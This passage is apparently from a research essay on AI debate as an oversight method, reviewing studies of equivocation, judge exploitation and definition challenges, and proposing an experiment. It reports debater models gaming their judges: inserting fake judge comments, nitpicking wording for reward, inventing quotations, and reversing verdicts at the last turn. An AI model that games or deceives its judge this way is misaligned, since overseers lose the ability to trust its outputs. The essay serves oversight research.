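All these findings are qualitative. The write-up doesn't report how many debates took place, how accurate the judges were, or whether any set of rules met the target. It reports that cross-examination seemed to help, but gives no figures. The team tested its rules mostly on itself and a few contractors, and in one debate Barnes played both sides. These debates are good evidence that a capable person can exploit an ambiguous word, but they can't show how often that would change a verdict.

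### What trained critics complain about

In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al.) reported training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play two roles in a debate. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

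The researchers tested whether Bob would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the judge instead of doing the task. When they trained Alice without Bob, she learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

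Bob learned two main kinds of criticism. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or not justified, and he nitpicked ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers were supposed to be real or complex. The quibbles about wording sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

Although that is reassuring about the judge, Bob still has an incentive to quibble. If Alice is right and Bob admits it, he can expect a reward of about 0, whereas a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns him 0.125. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. He learned to nitpick even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. So AI debaters may dispute wording even when the rules include no special move for it. A refundable deposit might discourage this. If Bob had to stake 0.2 on a complaint about wording and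 got it back only if he won a majority of the votes, winning one vote in eight would leave him 0.075 worse off than conceding.

The judge also had advantages that it wouldn't have in a debate about whether a plan is safe. It only had to decide whether a final answer was right, and it could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him.

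Wells, Velja and colleagues found a more successful critic in July 2026, in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. They used smaller models and competition mathematics problems. The model that proposed solutions became more accurate, but the judge became worse at recognising correct ones. In the four-turn version, the critic spoke last, and it learned to say at first that a solution seemed correct, then call it wrong when the proposer could no longer reply.

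A typical complaint was that the solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". The researchers scored solutions by their final answers, so the critic was in effect using a stricter meaning of "correct" than they were. An honest proposer could have used a definition challenge to ask whether a correct solution had to include a complete proof, but a debater with no turns left cannot make one. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. Their published results come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that critics can argue this way than of how often they do.

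### Whether judges benefit from more rounds

A definition subdebate makes a debate longer, which is worthwhile only if the judge learns something from the extra rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. Most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement, and debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

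Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob when the judge was at full strength. But with the weakened judge, her reply brought accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level without the reply. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) selected the arguments that scored best with the judge instead of training the debaters. In some settings this favoured arguments that exploited the judge's mistakes, but longer debates reduced the problem.

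So extra rounds seem most useful when the judge is weak or the debaters have learned to exploit it, which is also when an ambiguous word is most dangerous. But these experiments used mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where most words have exact meanings, and the extra rounds were not about any particular word.

### When the experiment limits ambiguity

Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual questions in ordinary language. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People became more accurate after reading a debate. They did not improve after questioning a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while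 the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Because the rules kept each debater to one line of argument, these results are weak evidence about whether people notice when a word changes its meaning. They may still help decide who should rule on a disputed word. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, with more weight for confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, people discussed the question after the debate, which did not improve their accuracy. Panels of copies of one AI model did worse when they had to reach a consensus. If these findings also hold for questions of meaning, the members of a panel that rules on a word should vote independently.

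Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, came closer to testing disputes about meaning. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI models disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, the models tried to find the truth together and could change their answers. On every turn, they had to list their disagreements, including conceptual ones and unstated assumptions, and say which model had the better argument on each. The judge's instructions included checking that definitions were consistent with the final answer.

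Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% with two separate advisers who never saw each other's arguments. Always choosing the stronger model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than all three. Debate was slightly better when the judge was stronger. The researchers also assumed that the models were broadly honest, but equivocation matters most when one of them isn't.

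The models nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both models had settled on the same misreading of a question, that judge would almost certainly have accepted it.

Asking an opponent to apply a term can be quicker than arguing about what it means, as in one of their example debates. The debaters have to give "the correct intermediate result", a loosely used phrase, for the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. One debater says 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The other says 6, arguing that 3 + 3 = 6 is a helpful step, but never shows how to get from there to 24. The first debater doesn't define "intermediate result" but keeps asking for a complete calculation that uses 6, and the judge sides with them.

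None of the four studies by Kenton, Wells, Carro, Jiang and their colleagues reports how often debaters equivocated, and none gave debaters a separate move for challenging a definition. The studies show that critics can learn to dispute wording and standards, but not whether a formal way to challenge definitions would help.

### Arguments about the motion

Competitive debaters have a formal way to challenge a definition. In American policy debate, both teams know the motion in advance, and the affirmative team proposes a plan for carrying it out. The negative team can respond that the plan doesn't fall under the motion, an argument called topicality. The negative team usually defines a word in the motion, explains why the plan doesn't fit that definition, and gives reasons why the judge should prefer the definition and decide the round on this point. By convention, a negative team that wins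 on topicality wins the round, however good the plan is.

Suppose the motion is that the government should "substantially increase" space exploration, and the affirmative team proposes one new telescope. The negative team defines "substantially" as "by at least 10%" and points out that the telescope would add only 2% to the budget. The affirmative team offers a looser definition. The teams then argue about which definition would make for fairer debates. The negative team might say that nobody could prepare for every plan that adds 2% to the budget.

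This definition subdebate can decide the whole game, and the affirmative team risks more in it than the negative team does. The affirmative team normally loses the round if it loses the argument about "substantially", but if it wins, it normally still has to defend its plan. The negative team can usually drop the argument later with little harm to its case, so it has a reason to try it even against a plan that is clearly on topic. Bob's quibbles about real and complex numbers were attractive for the same reason.

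Time limits add to the pressure. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former policy debater, describes a high-school round in which the negative team speaks for 8 minutes and then another 5. The affirmative team then has 5 minutes to answer. Many debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Answering even a weak objection takes time that the other team needs for its own case.

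The post recommends another rule of policy debate, which bans new arguments in the last four speeches. In a comment, Ethan Elasky, a former debater who now studies AI debate, proposes a stricter version in which every argument must either appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. Under this version, a debater would have to challenge a term when it first appears, or when the opponent first uses it in a different sense, so a critic could no longer save a complaint about the meaning of "correct" for the last turn.

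The commenters doubted that AI researchers should copy human debate formats. David Africa, a former champion in parliamentary debating, thought researchers could learn more from these formats about how debate fails than about how well it could work. Elasky agreed and added that in the most competitive formats, debaters often don't debate the motion. The post's author conceded that topicality arguments in real rounds are "ridiculous", but thought the rules were still worth studying because people had refined them over decades.

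Policy debate shows that skilled competitors will argue about definitions whenever it helps them win. We can't tell from it whether those arguments lead judges to the truth, because debaters compete to win and the motions usually have no known right answer.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could start with questions that have clear answers, such as the physics puzzles. For each question, researchers would write two arguments for the same wrong answer. In one, a key word changes meaning between steps. The other contains a factual mistake but uses each word consistently, even if some words are ambiguous. A challenge to a word's meaning in the second argument would usually be spurious.

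Debaters would then argue each version under three sets of rules:

- **No definition challenges.** Debaters can object to a word only in the course of an ordinary argument.
- **Extra rounds.** Debaters still can't challenge definitions, but the debate is as long as one with a subdebate.
- **Definition subdebates.** Either debater can challenge a word, and the judge's ruling binds both sides for the rest of the debate.

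The second set is needed because extra rounds might help the judge even if nobody used them to discuss definitions. With AI debaters, the researchers could easily add a fourth set, in which the opponent questions saved copies of the debater. Each judge should see only one version of a question, since a judge who had already spotted the trick would look for it again.

The researchers should measure the judges' accuracy separately for the two kinds of argument, along with the length of the debates and the number of spurious challenges. They should also count how often an honest debater with the right answer loses an argument about a word. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%, they would need about 360 verdicts for each kind of argument under each set of rules. The three sets would require 2,160 verdicts in total, or 360 hours of judging at ten minutes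 each.

A single average accuracy could be misleading. Suppose definition challenges raise accuracy from 50% to 70% when the dishonest debater equivocates, but lower it from 80% to 75% when nobody does, because spurious challenges confuse the judge. They would then improve overall accuracy only if debaters equivocated in more than 20% of debates. Nobody knows how often debaters equivocate, so the researchers should also count equivocations in debates where they haven't planted any.

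Researchers would also have to train debaters under each set of rules, because untrained ones may be too cooperative. Early in training, the critic Bob often conceded. Wells and colleagues estimate that one of their training runs cost about $250, so three runs under each of three sets of rules would cost about $2,250. Larger models could easily cost ten times as much. People who don't know which side is honest could then mark the spurious challenges in a sample, to show whether debaters make more of them as training goes on.
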